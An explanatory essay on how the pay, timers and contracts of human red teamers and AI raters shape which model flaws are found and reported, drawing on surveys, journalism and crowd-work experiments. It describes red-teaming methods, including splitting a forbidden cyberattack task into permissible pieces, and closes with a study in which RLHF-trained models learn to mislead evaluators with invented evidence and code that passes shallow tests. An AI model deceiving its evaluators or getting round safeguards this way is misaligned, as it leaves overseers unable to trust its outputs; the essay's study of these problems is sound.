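# How the working conditions of human red teamers and raters affect what they find and report

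## What red teamers and raters do, and how their conditions can affect a finding

Red teamers deliberately try to make an AI system fail or produce harm, so that someone can fix the failure or disclose it. Companies pay raters, also called annotators or data labellers, to judge, compare or label data or AI outputs. A finding is a failure, or a judgement about an output, that either kind of worker records and passes on to whoever commissioned the work.

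According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), the US military coined the term "red teaming" for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. Security engineers borrowed the term for staged break-ins to computer systems. AI developers then adopted it from them and widened it to include attempts to draw hateful, dangerous or false output from a model.

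Few researchers have measured directly whether a red teamer's pay, hours or contract changes which flaws that person misses. In an essay, Gillespie and colleagues attribute this partly to limited access, since outsiders get little opportunity to study commercial red teams and companies have little incentive to disclose how they work. Most claims about the link are therefore inferred from three older fields: paid crowd work, content moderation on social media, and software security.

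### One task of each kind

Gillespie and colleagues mention a red teamer who plays an innocent user with a history of an eating disorder and asks for dieting advice. The tester might start with an ordinary question about losing weight, reveal the history over the next few messages, and see whether the model starts to supply calorie targets. If it does, the tester has to decide whether the answer is bad enough to count, save the conversation, describe the problem, and start again with another persona. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this loop of impersonating, anticipating, documenting and repeating "interactional labor".

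Deciding whether a reply is harmful can be hard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes how the company's policy experts reviewed long conversations about disordered eating. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks at release.) When users described restricting their food, the model still tended to calculate figures such as calorie estimates, mostly to try to persuade them to eat more. This worries the experts because users can treat such figures as benchmarks. A tester who didn't know this might well have judged the same replies kind and useful, and not reported them.

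Suppose a rater is shown two answers to a user who asked whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. Answer A is short, fluent and reassuring, but wrong. Answer B warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and interfere with some of these medicines, and suggests asking a pharmacist. The rater clicks on the answer they judge better, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Judging by tone takes seconds, while looking up the interaction takes several minutes, which the platform may not pay for.

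### From a click to a model's behaviour

Developers use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards responses that raters prefer. It begins with comparisons like the one above, in large numbers. The developer then fits a reward model to them: a second model that gives each response a score, adjusted until the scores reproduce the raters' choices as well as possible. In the usual formula, if the two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), then

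probability that a rater prefers B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

In the last step, the main model generates new responses and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for becoming too different from the starting model.

The formula shows how a rater's working conditions can affect the product. In an invented example, if careful raters choose the correct answer B 90% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, about 2.2. If hurried raters choose it only 60% of the time, the gap shrinks to about 0.4, and training favours correct answers less strongly. Below 50%, the sign flips and training pushes the model towards the fluent mistake. Random slips partly cancel out over many labels, but more labels from the same raters under the same timer only reinforce the effect of a shared habit,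 such as trusting fluent answers because there is no time to check them.

### Who does the work, and for whom

The people who do this work have very different relationships with the developer. Employees have the security of a full-time job, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and that non-disclosure agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. They know how models work but often have little training in the languages, histories or laws that would help them recognize a harm. Developers bring in outside experts partly for that reason. OpenAI recruited more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, though most came from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the teams that police abuse at technology companies. Outside experts often receive a better reputation, job prospects or free use of the model instead of money.

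Crowd workers take small tasks through an online platform. In an early project, Anthropic's researchers asked several hundred untrained crowd workers to "make the AI behave badly" and to judge how harmful the answers were. Bounty hunters work independently and earn money only if they submit a flaw that qualifies. Anthropic included a live bug bounty in the tests for a model it released in June 2026. Volunteers also take part. More than 2,000 people, including some children, attacked large language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

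Many of these workers are supplied by a vendor, which is an outsourcing company or platform. Gillespie and colleagues see developers shifting red teaming to vendors, often overseas, and warn that labour protections become harder to assert when companies spread the work across a global contingent workforce. Anthropic says it engages workers through "data work platforms" to choose between responses, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. It says it will work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards, which it writes into procurement contracts. This two-sentence description gives no rates of pay, hours or numbers of workers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card that followed in November, found no meaningful differences in the corresponding section.

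A contract of this kind binds the vendor, but whether a worker gets a break or a fair rate depends on what the vendor does and whether anyone checks. Findings pass back along the same chain, and each company on the way can drop or reword them.

### What people still do in 2026

Software now does much of the attacking. Anthropic runs an automated attacker that imitates a human red teamer trying to get help with cyberattacks. It can call the target model up to 400 times, is notified when the safeguards block it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A separate program checks whether the attack worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) written by attacker models such as the company's GPT-Red.

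People still help create the tests and review the results. For Anthropic's tests of long conversations, policy experts write a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, an older Claude model plays that user, and experts read the transcripts to describe what went wrong. OpenAI draws some of its hardest test requests from adversarial human red teaming. Before releasing an earlier model in April, OpenAI carried out targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

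The automated attackers also depend on earlier human work. Gray Swan, a security company that holds public red-teaming competitions, trains its attacking software partly on techniques from its competition platform. It also built a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email that an AI agent will read. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the competitors' submissions and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. The benchmark therefore lacks any approach that no competitor had the time or incentive to try, as well as many that worked against only one model. Automation removes the fatigue of repetition but does little about the blind spots that automated attackers inherit from people.

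### Four stages between a flaw and a report

A flaw appears in a report only if someone looks in the right place, recognises it, records it and passes it on. Working conditions can affect each of these steps.

How much a tester finds can depend heavily on how much effort they put into searching, as automated tests show. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic puts the chance that an attacker succeeds against Claude Opus 5 at 0.4% with one attempt and 4.8% with fifteen, so a tester who stops early makes the same model look safer. For human testers, a deadline, a target number of conversations or a payment per finding may determine when they stop. Raters don't choose their material, so for them searching means how thoroughly they examine an answer before rating it.

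Red teamers and raters need knowledge and attention to recognize a problem, as the calorie estimates show. Whether they then record it depends on the form and on whether they are paid for the time it takes to fill in. The menu behind ChatGPT's thumbs-down button, for example, includes options such as "Not factually correct" and "Refused when it shouldn't have", according to Gillespie and colleagues. A complaint that fits none of the options is easily lost.

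Whether a reported finding counts as a failure depends on the judgement of the people who review it as well as the tester's. Trajectory Labs, a firm under contract to Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was work its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that were each permissible. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the decisive steps. The number of failures is therefore eleven if every reported break counts, four if only working exploits count, and zero if Fable 5.1 must have produced the exploit alone. Anthropic published enough detail for readers to see the disagreement and decide for themselves, which a count alone would not have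 allowed.

Losses at successive stages multiply, as the following example with invented figures shows. A model has 100 flaws that show within a few messages and 100 that emerge only in long conversations. The testers have short task timers (limits on the time a platform allows, or pays for, on one task), so they seldom hold long conversations, and they find the flaws there harder to recognise and write up. The example treats recording a flaw and passing it on as a single stage, called reporting. The probability given for each stage applies only to flaws that survived the stage before.

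| | Quick flaws | Slow flaws |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that testers search where the flaw lies | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that they then recognise it | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance that they then report it | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected number in the report | about 65 | 6 |

A reader would conclude that quick flaws are about eleven times as common as slow ones, when the true numbers are equal. The report also lacks the information needed to correct this error. Six slow flaws in a report could mean that the model has 100 and conditions for finding them were poor, or that it has about nine and conditions were as good as those for the quick ones.

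Fixing all three stages would raise the number from six to 65, but fixing only one would help much less. If the testers reported slow flaws as reliably as quick ones, the number would rise to about 11. If they instead searched for slow flaws as often as quick ones, it would rise to 24.

Hiring more testers may not solve the problem either if they all work under the same conditions. Suppose ten people test the same model, and each has an independent 6% chance of reporting any given slow flaw. Together they would report about 46 of the 100, because some would catch flaws that others missed by chance. Now suppose the search figure of 0.2 reflects a timer that applies to everyone, so that none of them can find 80 of the slow flaws. Then ten testers would report about 19, and a hundred could never report more than 20.

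### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Nobody has real values for that table, and some of the available kinds of evidence could supply them better than others. A field experiment would give the clearest answer. A platform would randomly assign paid raters to, say, five or fifteen minutes per item, hide the same known flaws in both groups' items, and count how many each group caught. Random assignment balances skill and motivation between the groups, apart from chance differences, so a clear gap in the counts would be due to the time allowed.

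Natural experiments rank next. A company changes its pay or rules on some date, or in only one country, and researchers compare the work done with and without the change. The weakness is that something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of tasks or the people willing to take them.

Surveys reach more workplaces than experiments do, but the answers depend on who chooses to reply. A major limit of both surveys and interviews for this subject is that people can't report flaws they failed to notice. A tester who says the timer felt too short can't say what they would have found with another hour. Interviews are a weaker guide than surveys to how common a problem is because they include few people (one study of red-teaming practice drew on 17 practitioners), but they are much better at showing how a finding gets lost.

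Journalism and court filings rank last as evidence of whether working conditions affect what workers find and report. Reporters look for cases bad enough to be news, and a legal complaint sets out one side's allegations before any court has tested them. These sources rank higher as evidence of what the conditions are. Where non-disclosure agreements keep workers silent, a pay record obtained by a reporter or a contract attached to a lawsuit may be the best documentation available.

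Evidence from neighbouring fields needs to be discounted further, by an amount that depends on the field. Crowd work is closest to rating, because it is often the same job on the same kind of platform. Content moderators deal with much the same material as red teamers, from graphic violence to child abuse, often under similar contracts. But moderators judge what other people have posted, while red teamers have to invent a scenario and get the model to produce the harmful output. Software security has the longest experience with bounties, but a software bug will usually reappear when someone repeats the steps. A language model may answer the same prompt differently, which makes a finding harder to confirm and easier to dismiss.

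## Hiring and paying testers and raters

Developers and vendors rarely publish the pay and other terms they offer red teamers and raters, so most public information comes from workers, unions, reporters and job adverts. Known rates range from a few dollars a day to $300 an hour, and differences in pay don't always reflect how hard the work is.

### What the work pays

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies Google with raters for AI products that include the Gemini assistant. It employed about 1,400 raters in the United States in May 2025. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that generalist raters started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually hold a master's degree or a doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. Raters hired through staffing agencies received about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agencies took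 their cut. Bansal, reporting for WIRED in September 2025, gave higher figures for super raters but a similar ratio, with $28 to $32 an hour for those GlobalLogic employed directly and $18 to $22 for those hired through contractors.

One of the first super raters, a former schoolteacher, spent a year classed as temporary, without paid leave or holiday pay. He got a small raise when he was promoted, but 70% of the other promoted workers got none. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said Hitachi, as the employer, is responsible for the raters' conditions.

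*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives a wider picture of the US. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. Those surveyed named 28 vendors in total. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. The median was $14.60 an hour for part-time employees and $21.00 for full-time employees. Independent contractors reported $20.50, but US law gives them no minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation.

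The hourly rate also leaves out unpaid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. More than half were not paid for the tests they took to qualify for work, and 56% of contractors were not paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Someone on the median wage who works 29 paid hours and waits eight unpaid ones earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

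These figures don't describe the average American data worker, because the union and TechEquity found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably reach people with complaints more easily than contented ones. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. Contractors, for example, make up 23% of the sample in one passage and 19% in another. Still, people generally know what they earn, and a median of $15 is close to the $16 starting rate that Fraizer found at GlobalLogic.

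In poorer countries, platforms often pay by the task. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from her home in Colombia, earns 5 to 25 US cents per task, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (AFP, in Dawn, 2025). Koebler (2026) reported from Nairobi in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan labellers often earn just a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, labelled video for eight hours a day and then started a second job, posing as a chatbot. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which is campaigning for better pay and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

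AFP reported that Remotasks, a subsidiary of the large US vendor Scale AI, pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. These claims can't both be true of the same hours, and neither came with pay records. They may differ because the company divides the price of a task by the time it expects the task to take, while workers divide it by the time they spent.

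Meanwhile, a better-paid market has developed for people with specialist knowledge. On 5 December 2026 the median advertised rate was $50 an hour across 3,262 rates on 49 platforms, according to the commercial job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Rates vary widely even within one field. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, lists $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. A reader who learns that "medical experts" rated a dataset therefore knows little about what the vendor paid for or who took the work.

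Adverts also omit how many hours a successful applicant gets. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more in a market where even elite workers are expendable. Someone who gets eight hours a week at $50 an hour earns $400, less than the survey's median worker earned in 29 hours at $15.

### Who sets the terms

A vendor's own finances limit what it can offer. Many vendors rely heavily on contracts with one or a few technology companies, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies. SOMO found that a single client could account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. Large developers, by contrast, keep several vendors and can move work between them.

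US workers who rated for Google through the vendor Appen won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaining and organising. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had supplied roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen then cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. Google said that it ended the contract for efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The order of events doesn't prove that Google ended the contract because of the pay rise, but other vendors could easily conclude that it did.

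Workers can also lose work when a client leaves for reasons unrelated to them. Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and Google cut ties with the company, reportedly because it did not want a rival to see its data and plans. Scale AI laid off 200 employees and 500 contractors a month later. The company told SOMO that it remains independent and that no evidence links Meta's investment to what its contributors earn.

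Buyers could use their power over vendors to demand better working conditions, as Anthropic says it does in its procurement contracts. Amazon recommends data-labelling vendors to customers of its cloud marketplace. It screens these vendors for cybersecurity, technology controls and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but SOMO found no sign that it screens for working conditions.

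### The platform-work convention of June 2026

Some of these terms may eventually become law. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, known as Convention 193. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu report in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* that the vote was 406 to 8, with the United States against.

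The treaty covers people who work online as well as drivers and couriers, whether they are employees or self-employed. It also covers intermediaries, such as a subcontractor between the platform and the worker. Several of its rules address complaints in the US survey, where 31% of respondents said a vendor had suspended them at some point, usually without pay. A state that ratifies must require platforms to pay workers on time and in full, and to tell them how automated systems monitor and evaluate them. Workers can ask for a written explanation when such a system makes a decision that seriously harms their access to work, and for a review if it withholds their pay or suspends their account.

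The treaty requires states to ensure a minimum wage only for platform workers in an employment relationship. States need only consider extending it to others. MacDonald and colleagues describe the duty more broadly, writing that governments must ensure a minimum wage for platform workers. A self-employed labeller paid by the task could still earn less than the minimum wage in a country that complies fully. The treaty also has no article on working time, so whether waiting for tasks counts as work will depend on national law.

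The treaty has two further gaps that matter for AI work. It defines a platform as a business that organises work using automated decision-making, so it may not cover a vendor whose managers assign and review tasks themselves. It also places duties on platforms and intermediaries but not on the developer that orders the ratings, which it classes as a "requestor".

The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the convention binds only states that ratify it. It takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't have changed anyone's conditions yet. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to *Mauritius*, a notice from BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions.

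### What a price per task rewards

The way a company pays can matter as much as the amount. Platforms that pay a fixed price per task, called a piece rate, usually base it on how long they expect the task to take. A $2 task expected to take six minutes pays $20 an hour only if the worker takes exactly six minutes.

| Minutes per task | Tasks per hour | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | $30 |
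| 6 | 10 | $20 |
| 12 | 5 | $10 |

A rater paid $2 per task might compare two answers about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets. Judging them by tone might take four minutes, and looking up the interaction might take twelve. The extra eight minutes earn nothing, and if more tasks are waiting, the rater could have earned $4 by doing two of them in that time. Hourly pay has the same effect if the platform pays only for a task's estimated length. A worker at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that this had happened with video reviews.

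Rejecting bad work changes the sum less than one might expect. If the platform refuses to pay for a fraction q of the hurried rater's tasks and accepts all of the careful rater's, their hourly earnings are equal when

30 × (1 − q) = 10, so q = 2/3.

Hurrying therefore pays better as long as the platform rejects less than two-thirds of the hurried work. The threat of suspension is a stronger deterrent because it puts all future earnings at risk. But it works only if the platform can tell careless ratings from careful ones, and 86% of the survey's respondents said the standards they had to meet were somewhat or very unclear.

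A piece rate rewards knowledge when knowledge is what makes a rater fast. A pharmacist may spot the mistake about ibuprofen in seconds, earn well above the expected rate and still be right. But the payment record looks the same for a pharmacist and for someone who guessed.

Red teamers may face a harsher version, in which they earn nothing unless the attack works. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described two-hour slots for "adversarial probing" in which testers received nothing if the model hadn't broken by the end. This is one person's account of one project, but the incentives are clear. If the fee were $60 and each attempt filled the whole slot, a tester would average $27 an hour against a weak model that breaks 90% of the time, but $6 an hour against a strong one that breaks 20% of the time.

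Under those terms, a sensible tester reuses a trick that worked last week instead of trying an unfamiliar kind of harm, and reports a borderline reply as a break. Two hours of competent attacks that all fail are useful evidence about a model's safety, but the developer may not learn about them because the tester has no reason to document them.

### What experiments show about pay and quality

*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) tested whether crowd workers do better work for more money. Mason and Watts asked 611 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to put sets of traffic-camera pictures in the order they were taken. They randomly assigned each person to receive nothing extra, one cent, five cents or ten cents per set, and let people stop when they liked. Better-paid workers sorted more sets, but not more accurately.

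The workers' own views of fair pay suggest why. Those paid one cent thought five cents would be fair, those paid five thought eight, and those paid ten thought thirteen. Workers at every rate felt somewhat underpaid, so higher pay did not make them feel more obliged to work carefully.

In a second experiment, with word-search puzzles, Mason and Watts paid some workers for each completed puzzle and others for each word they found. Those paid per puzzle did better work at lower cost. Workers used the unit of payment to judge when they had finished. A buyer of red teaming can similarly pay per prompt, which encourages many shallow attempts, or pay for a full investigation of one kind of harm.

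Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses can improve the quality of work on "effort-responsive" tasks, where extra effort improves the result. They gave Mechanical Turk workers a base payment of 50 cents to find spelling mistakes in a text, and offered some of them a $1 bonus for finding enough of the mistakes. The bonus improved the work. Its exact threshold made little difference, though a bonus had to be large enough for people to notice. Bonuses had no effect on some other tasks, because trying harder didn't produce better answers.

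Extra effort improves some kinds of testing and rating more than others. It probably helps testers search for flaws, since a second hour of attacks can reach places that the first did not. It probably also helps raters check factual claims, provided they may look things up and know which sources to trust. It helps much less when someone without medical training judges a cardiology answer, and a bonus may only lead that rater to spend longer guessing. A buyer can cheaply test whether effort helps by giving a small group different amounts of time on items with known answers and seeing whether accuracy rises with time.

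Ho and colleagues also found that workers see ordinary payment as partly conditional, because they expect the requester to reject very bad work. Where requesters can reject work, a flat rate therefore already gives workers a weak incentive to do good work, which may hide some of the effect of adding another incentive.

Low pay could still do harm despite the results of these experiments. Most importantly, the researchers recruited people first and assigned their pay afterwards. This isolates the effect of pay on effort, but excludes any effect pay could have on quality by changing who applies and who stays. Both experiments were also short, involved small sums and took place years before anyone trained chatbots on preference labels.

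### Who takes the work, and who stays

The US survey gives some idea of who accepts these terms. A third of respondents had a disability, and several interviewees said they needed to work from home because of illness or caring duties. More than half of respondents had at least one other job. Their median time with their current employer was one year, and only 21% had stayed longer than three. Some raters brought valuable experience, such as a former victims' advocate who volunteered for disturbing material because they knew how to handle it. Flexible remote work can attract capable people whom ordinary employers overlook, but job insecurity makes it hard to keep them long enough to learn the guidelines and how the model tends to behave.

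Turnover may be far worse elsewhere. A Kenyan worker named Ephantus told reporters for the Pulitzer Center that most recruits at one company went unpaid for their first month. He said that perhaps ten in a hundred stayed, and the company then asked for another hundred. If he is right, the workers who stay are those who could afford a month without pay or had no alternative, which has little to do with how good their judgement is.

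Piece rates also create a selection effect, even before anyone leaves. Suppose half the raters take four minutes per task and choose the better answer 60% of the time, while the other half take twelve minutes and choose it 90% of the time. If everyone works the same hours, the hurried raters produce three times as many labels as the careful ones. About 68% of the labels are then correct, although the average rater is right 75% of the time. If half of the careful raters then leave because $10 an hour is too little, the share of correct labels drops to about 64%, even though no individual rater has become less careful.

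High pay can attract better candidates, but it also attracts unqualified ones, so the vendor has to check credentials and then use the expertise it hires. A biologist with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people with and without advanced degrees did the same work on all but one task. A business specialist at Outlier said a reviewer without a business background had marked an answer down. Managers suggested making up the lost score by doing more tasks, since a proper appeal took too much labour. In both cases the company could truthfully say it had recruited an expert, but the expertise had little influence on the data.

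### Rating outside one's expertise

In late 2024, Google stopped letting GlobalLogic's contractors on Gemini skip rating tasks outside their expertise, Rollet reported in TechCrunch that December. Under the earlier guidelines, raters were to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. The new version read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip a task if the prompt or response was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

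One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified. After the story appeared, Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It added that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it, when taken together, measure how well its systems work.

That reply answers part of the concern. A rater with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart disease is clear and well organised, and a form with separate scores for style and accuracy could separate that judgement from the medical one. An unrestricted right to skip would also create problems, because raters paid by the task have a reason to skip anything slow, and the hardest prompts might never get a rating. But if Google uses the scores to measure quality, an uninformed score can still mislead it about where Gemini makes mistakes. The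 note about missing knowledge prevents this only if it stays attached to the score and someone acts on it.

How often raters work beyond their competence is harder to establish. In the 2025 survey, 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and another 37% said this happened at least once a month. Those answers cover many vendors and don't separate a lack of training from a lack of deeper expertise, which vendors mostly can't supply.

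### Handing the task to an AI model

Raters under these conditions can also save time by asking a chatbot. A rater who pastes in a $2 task and copies out the answer in a minute earns $120 an hour.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a larger follow-up, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated a rate of around 30% among workers who had no instructions about using models. The rate fell by about half when workers were asked not to use a model and doing so was made harder, for example by disabling copy and paste. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of the participants they surveyed on an online research platform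 admitted using a model to help with open-ended questions.

About a third is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for paid writing tasks, but a poor guide to rating at the end of 2026. These studies' data are older than their publication dates, and models have since become much better at such work. None of the three studies measured preference labels. A classifier can examine the text of a summary, but a rating may leave only a click, which looks the same whether a person or a model chose it.

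When raters consult a chatbot, their preference labels may reflect its output instead of their own judgment. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also share its mistakes, which extra labels won't cancel out. Red-team prompts written with a chatbot could also be repetitive, since Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries written with a model's help resembled one another. A developer that already runs automated attackers would then be paying people for attacks similar to those it already generates.

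Yet banning chatbots can make the work worse. When the researchers asked workers not to use a model, the workers' summaries contained fewer of the essential keywords. A rater who uses a chatbot to find the official guidance on ibuprofen, and then reads it, will probably judge the two answers better than one who relies on tone. To get that benefit, buyers could let raters use chatbots to look things up, require them to record when they did, and pay for the time spent checking what the chatbot found.

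## Time limits, workload and fatigue

Many vendors use timers to hold raters to the expected time for each task. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that GlobalLogic had cut the timer on one of its projects for Google from 30 minutes to 15. Raters had those 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. On another GlobalLogic project, a worker hired through the staffing firm Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day with five minutes per task, while managers closely monitored her speed.

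Google's raters already faced short deadlines in 2023, as the company tried to catch up with ChatGPT. Bloomberg saw documents that allowed as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to a passage reproduced by OSnews. Raters for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, were to grade some answers from what they knew or a quick web search, and their guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a training example about the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

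Judging by those guidelines, some short timers seem deliberate. A company that wants a quick impression of whether an answer seems helpful has no reason to pay for half an hour of research. But the score is misleading if someone later treats it as a judgement of accuracy.

One rater told the Guardian that she felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google gave much the same reply as it had about raters working outside their expertise. Tangermann quotes both the rater and Google in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*.

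Time pressure is also common outside Google's projects. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet estimated times, and more than half of those said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Over 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because of the time allowed, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping may be the honest choice, but it can leave the hardest items unrated.

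Vendors enforce time limits in different ways. The worker who reviewed videos for Telus could run over the limit, but earned only five minutes' pay even if a video lasted three hours. At Outlier, a former worker said, some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing. Someone 55 minutes into such a task has a strong incentive to submit whatever they have.

Competition between vendors can shorten task times further. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting where the head of the Google rating projects told staff to work faster or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet won the project.

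### What a timer does to fact-checking

Suppose an answer contains 12 checkable claims, one of them false. Reading the answer takes two minutes, and checking each claim takes three. The rater checks claims in random order and always recognises the false one on reaching it. If time runs out first, the rater marks the answer as accurate. A 30-minute limit leaves 28 minutes after reading, which is enough for nine checks, so the rater has a 9 in 12 chance of finding the error.

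| Timer | Claims checked | Chance that one rater finds the error | Chance that at least two of three raters find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9 | 75% | 84% |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 8% | 2% |

The last column applies if a developer has three raters judge the answer independently and goes with the majority. Voting improves the result with a 30-minute timer but worsens it with the shorter timers, because most raters then miss the error and outvote anyone who caught it.

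A developer could instead act whenever any rater reports an error, but several hurried raters would still be less likely to find it than one with enough time. If the developer pays for 30 minutes of work in total, one rater finds the error 75% of the time. The chance that at least one rater finds it falls to 56% with two raters working 15 minutes each, and to 41% with six working five minutes each, because every extra rater spends two minutes reading the answer again and some raters check the same claims.

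Real raters choose which claims to check, and an experienced one starts with whatever looks doubtful and may find an obvious error in the first five minutes. The example therefore fits better when the false claim looks as plausible as the other eleven. Better tools could also help as much as more time. If a good reference source cut each check to one minute, the rater could check all 12 claims before a 15-minute timer ran out.

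### What experiments on time limits have found

In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) tested whether time limits meant to make pay fairer would harm the quality of the work. When a task pays a flat fee, slow workers earn less per hour than fast ones, and a limit would bring their hourly earnings closer together.

Lim and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific, an online research platform, trained them to recognise ten breeds of dog, and showed each of them 250 photographs. They randomly assigned each person to see every photograph for 0.1 seconds, one second or 2.5 seconds, then let them take as long as they liked to choose a breed. Average accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at one second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds. The small dip at 2.5 seconds might reflect boredom, as Lim and colleagues suggest, since four people in that group complained that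 the task was too slow. It might also be chance, since each group had only about ten people.

Viewing time affected accuracy most when the dog was small in the frame, which these averages don't show. Accuracy on those pictures was 95.0% at one second but only 68.8% at 0.1 seconds.

Combining several workers' answers made up for much of the lost accuracy. Lim and colleagues drew three workers at a time from each group and kept only the pictures on which enough of them agreed. The remaining labels were more than 99% accurate, even in the fastest group. Voting works here because the average worker was right 88% of the time, whereas the 15-minute fact-checker finds the error only 33% of the time. But the fastest group agreed on only 161 of the 250 pictures, compared with 212 in the one-second group. Lim and colleagues suggest giving the other pictures to more workers or allowing more time for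 them. Dropping them instead leaves an accurate dataset that lacks many of the hard cases.

Lim and colleagues' conclusion that workers prefer shorter limits, which they drew from a mood questionnaire, is doubtful. Six people in the fastest group complained that the pictures went by too quickly. Their statistical test also gave a value of about 737, when the maximum for 30 people is 29, so the analysis probably treated many entries from the same person as coming from different people.

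Some time limits improve the work. Maddalena and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowd workers whether a document was relevant to a search query and made the document disappear after a set time. The workers' judgements came closest to experts' judgements when the document stayed visible for 25 to 30 seconds. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Walczyk and others in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure.

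These results are compatible with the fact-checking example. People can recognise a dog almost at once and can often tell what a document is about from a quick look, so a time limit on these tasks may mainly stop their attention from wandering. Fact-checking takes a series of separate steps, and workers can complete fewer of them under a shorter limit. Neither the dog experiment nor the search-results experiment required workers to check claims against outside sources, so a buyer who uses these experiments to justify a five-minute timer for medical answers is applying them to a very different task.

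*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied a task closer to what chatbot raters do. People had three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems, from before and after RLHF. The training did not make the answers more correct, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Among other things, the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that passed the simple tests a hurried person would run.

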